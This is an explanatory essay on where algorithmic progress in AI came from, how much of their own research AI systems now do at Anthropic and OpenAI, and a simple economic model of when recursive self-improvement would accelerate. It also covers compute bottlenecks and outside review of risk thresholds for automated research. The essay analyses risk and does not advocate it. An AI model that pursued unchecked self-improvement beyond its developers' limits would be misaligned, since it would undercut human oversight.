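*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to trace the gain to particular ideas. It estimates that Ho's trend implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold.

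The researchers began with a small modern transformer and replaced its components with older versions, one at a time, to see how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, multiplied to 21.7. But when the researchers compared the complete modern model directly with an LSTM, it was only 7.9 times as efficient, because the effects of the improvements partly overlapped.

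That left a gap of several thousandfold. To explain it, they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was about 8-fold at a fairly high error and 29-fold at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating to the size of training runs in 2023, they got 352-fold. The Chinchilla finding about how to balance model size and data added a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted added 2.6:

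352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

Their own total, before rounding, is a 3,360-fold gain, or 11.7 doublings. Because the gains multiply, it makes sense to divide the credit by counting doublings. The transformer supplied 8.5 of them, or 72%, and Chinchilla another 16%.

These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and nobody has trained an LSTM on the scale of a 2023 model. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so the real gap may be smaller. But when Gundlach and colleagues changed the assumed difference in scaling by 25% in either direction, the transformer and Chinchilla still accounted for most of the gain.

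If they are right, most of the algorithmic progress up to 2023 came from a single idea from 2017, and companies benefited from it gradually as they bought more chips. People who say AI needed a breakthrough and people who say it needed scale can both cite this result, since the idea would have helped much less without the chips.

It also makes the 2.8-fold annual trend a poor basis for forecasts. A company with no new ideas could train a larger transformer every year, always using mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. Its algorithms would seem to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers, because they would always be about twice as efficient as those.

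### Better data and private methods

Training text has improved along with model designs. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 by training small models on different combinations and scoring them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on scrapes of the whole internet and used software trained to pick out the text that helps a model most.

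The two kinds of improvement together came to 1.57-fold a year, far below Ho's figure. One reason is that gains that appear only at scale can't be measured in small models. Patel and Han think better designs were valuable mainly because they let developers train much larger models without the process breaking down. They also note that large models cope better with poor text, and that filtering the same internet can yield only limited gains.

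*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. But private methods also mattered a lot, with developers differing by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they needed to reach the same capability. That may be how Anthropic's recent gains could come mostly from better algorithms, as Kaplan says, even though compute explains most of the industry's progress.

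All these estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different assumptions could change some of them by nearly a factor of ten. The estimates also mostly leave out reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was roughly equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which would make it one of the larger ideas since the transformer.

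Progress in AI so far seems to have come from a few large ideas, years apart, with a lot of useful smaller work in between. AI is better placed to speed up the smaller work. Patel and Han relay AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that much of the progress in training data came from the kind of work automated researchers could do, such as training models on different data and comparing the results.

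### How much AI research AI already does

In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company set out a way to track how much of its research and development AI does. It estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the rating in Chinese:

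1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories.
2. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
3. A separate copy of Claude rated each on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (AI works entirely alone).

At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. No category reached level 5. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. To calculate the percentages, Anthropic weighted each category by the hours staff spent on it.

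In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had met the first goal by its own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

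By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Until June, they had worked less than the staff did. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that finds something useful in the same time.

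OpenAI's other figures show that the agents still depend on people. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still decide which ideas to pursue.

The best evidence on whether any of this speeds up progress comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved on a capability index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over roughly the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates between 1.1 and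 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current speedup, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI mainly assists researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

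If all research went twice as fast, an idea that people would have found in ten years would take five. But METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, where small improvements show up quickly. The search for a breakthrough like the transformer may not have sped up nearly as much.

### When AI improves the AI that does the research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached full recursive self-improvement and does not consider it inevitable. If it happened, progress could accelerate by itself, a prospect that led Altman to call for limits on it. Economists have a simple model of when such acceleration would occur.

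In the model, software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But ideas get harder to find. The balance between these effects depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

To double efficiency again, total research must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). That takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last doubling did, but AI now does it at twice the speed. Each further doubling takes

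2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. For r = 1.2, this is about 0.89, so progress speeds up. For r = 0.7, it is about 1.35, so progress slows down. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones go like this:

| Doubling of efficiency | Time if r = 1.2 | Time if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 5.3 months | 8.1 months |
| Fifth | 3.8 months | 20 months |
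| Tenth | 2.1 months | 87 months |
| All ten together | 38 months | 321 months |

Ten doublings make AI about 1,000 times as efficient. That takes a little over three years in one case and almost 27 in the other. If r stayed at 1.2 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about four and a half years. That is impossible, so r would eventually have to fall or progress would hit some other limit.

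AI could still progress very fast for a while with r below 1, because r doesn't determine the initial speed. If enough AI researchers were working to make the first doubling take one month, then with r = 0.7, ten doublings would take about four and a half years in total.

### Estimates of r

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts r at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The calculation divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. Efficiency has been doubling about 1.33 times a year, and the number of researchers at leading AI companies about 1.24 times a year:

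1.33 ÷ 1.24 ≈ 1.07.

With r = 1.07, each doubling would take about 4% less time than the last. At the bottom of the interval it would take 2.3 times as long, and at the top about two-thirds as long. Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates for several kinds of software:

| Basis | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
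| Computer vision, separate estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of these ranges include 1, so nobody can say with confidence whether progress would speed up or slow down.

Even with r above 1, research could stall on tasks that only people can do. Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. This condition probably holds, judging by how fast AI has moved on to longer tasks. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew the uncertain quantities at random. Tadepalli cautions that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak to support such an estimate.

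The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency will grow. Tadepalli relies mainly on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science test with openly available models. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of that kind of progress to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. If so, developers have to build the larger model first, and this kind of progress might not continue for long on a fixed number of chips.

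Tadepalli also uses an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, counting only the gains that don't depend on scale, which come to about 9% a year. Used alone, that figure would make r about 0.1, and the feedback would die out almost at once. It may seem like the right figure when compute is fixed, since a company that isn't adding chips can't get the gains that grow with scale.

But it leaves out large new ideas. If a company had still been using LSTMs in 2023 and had switched to transformers, it would have gotten the whole 352-fold gain without buying any chips. So AI research on fixed compute would probably slow down if only small improvements are left to find, but it could speed up a great deal if AI can find another idea as valuable as the transformer.

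### Experiments need compute

AI can think of ideas much faster than anyone can test them. Suppose a research project takes ten days. People spend four of them planning, writing code and interpreting the results, and the experiment runs on chips for the other six. If AI did all the human work instantly, the project would still take six days, so research would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

Nobody knows how tight this limit is in practice. Anthropic has estimated that to double overall progress, AI would have to raise its staff's productivity about ten times as much as the company had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes that to mean roughly a 40-fold speedup in research labor, and argues that a fivefold speedup would be enough. METR's finding that progress has already about doubled fits the fivefold figure better, unless AI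 has sped up Anthropic's staff enormously.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that experiments use. Existing estimates of how well research labor can substitute for compute range from hardly at all to quite easily. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as AI removes other bottlenecks. Its experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but its researchers also had many more chips than a year earlier, so the record can't be credited to AI agents alone.

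AI can reduce wasted computation by catching bugs before a run starts or stopping unpromising runs early. More efficient training also lets the same chips run more experiments. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly concludes that training data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

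The objection is strongest for large ideas. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was far smaller in small experiments than at 2023 scale, and some other ideas might even do worse than the old method in small models and beat it only in large ones. An AI with thousands of proposals but only enough chips for small tests could easily discard the best one.

### Ideas get harder to find

AI researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicate pages from training text. The next ones will take more work. Some people conclude that AI progress must slow down even if AI does the research.

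But the model already accounts for this. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so ideas had clearly become harder to find. Yet chip density doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled only about four times, which gives an r of roughly 5. If software research had a similar r, automating it would lead to very rapid acceleration.

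The estimate for computer chess suggests that software may not be like that. The chip industry also benefited from steadily growing demand and better equipment. Still, ideas can get harder to find whether r is above or below 1.

### Research taste

A computer can check a proof, but it can't check research taste, which is the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. Epoch AI's tests suggest that models are still weak at this.

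Research on algorithms is easier to check than most science, though. Researchers can measure whether a new method reaches the same loss with half the compute, without waiting for peer review. With a reliable score, AI can replace some taste with trial and error. This works best when each trial takes little compute, as with many small improvements, but someone still has to decide which unproven idea deserves a $100 million training run.

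AI's judgment may be getting better. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. It isn't clear whether "matched" means that Claude agreed with the researcher or did at least as well. If it means agreement, a high score would show only that Claude chooses as people do, but the next breakthrough may depend on a choice most researchers would reject.

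### Who measures the automation

Most figures on AI's share of research come from companies that sell AI. In Anthropic's case, Claude also did the rating. A separate copy of Claude might miss the same things as the first, and people outside the company can't inspect the 15,000 tasks.

Outside reviewers have found problems with Anthropic's figures before. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's case that its models posed little risk from automated research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options.

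METR's own assessment later in the year is more independent. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work. But METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

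The companies don't necessarily exaggerate, since high figures can also bring regulation and awkward questions about safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations the same kind of access its internal risk teams have. These evaluators could check the ratings against the work, for example by having experienced researchers rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's answers.
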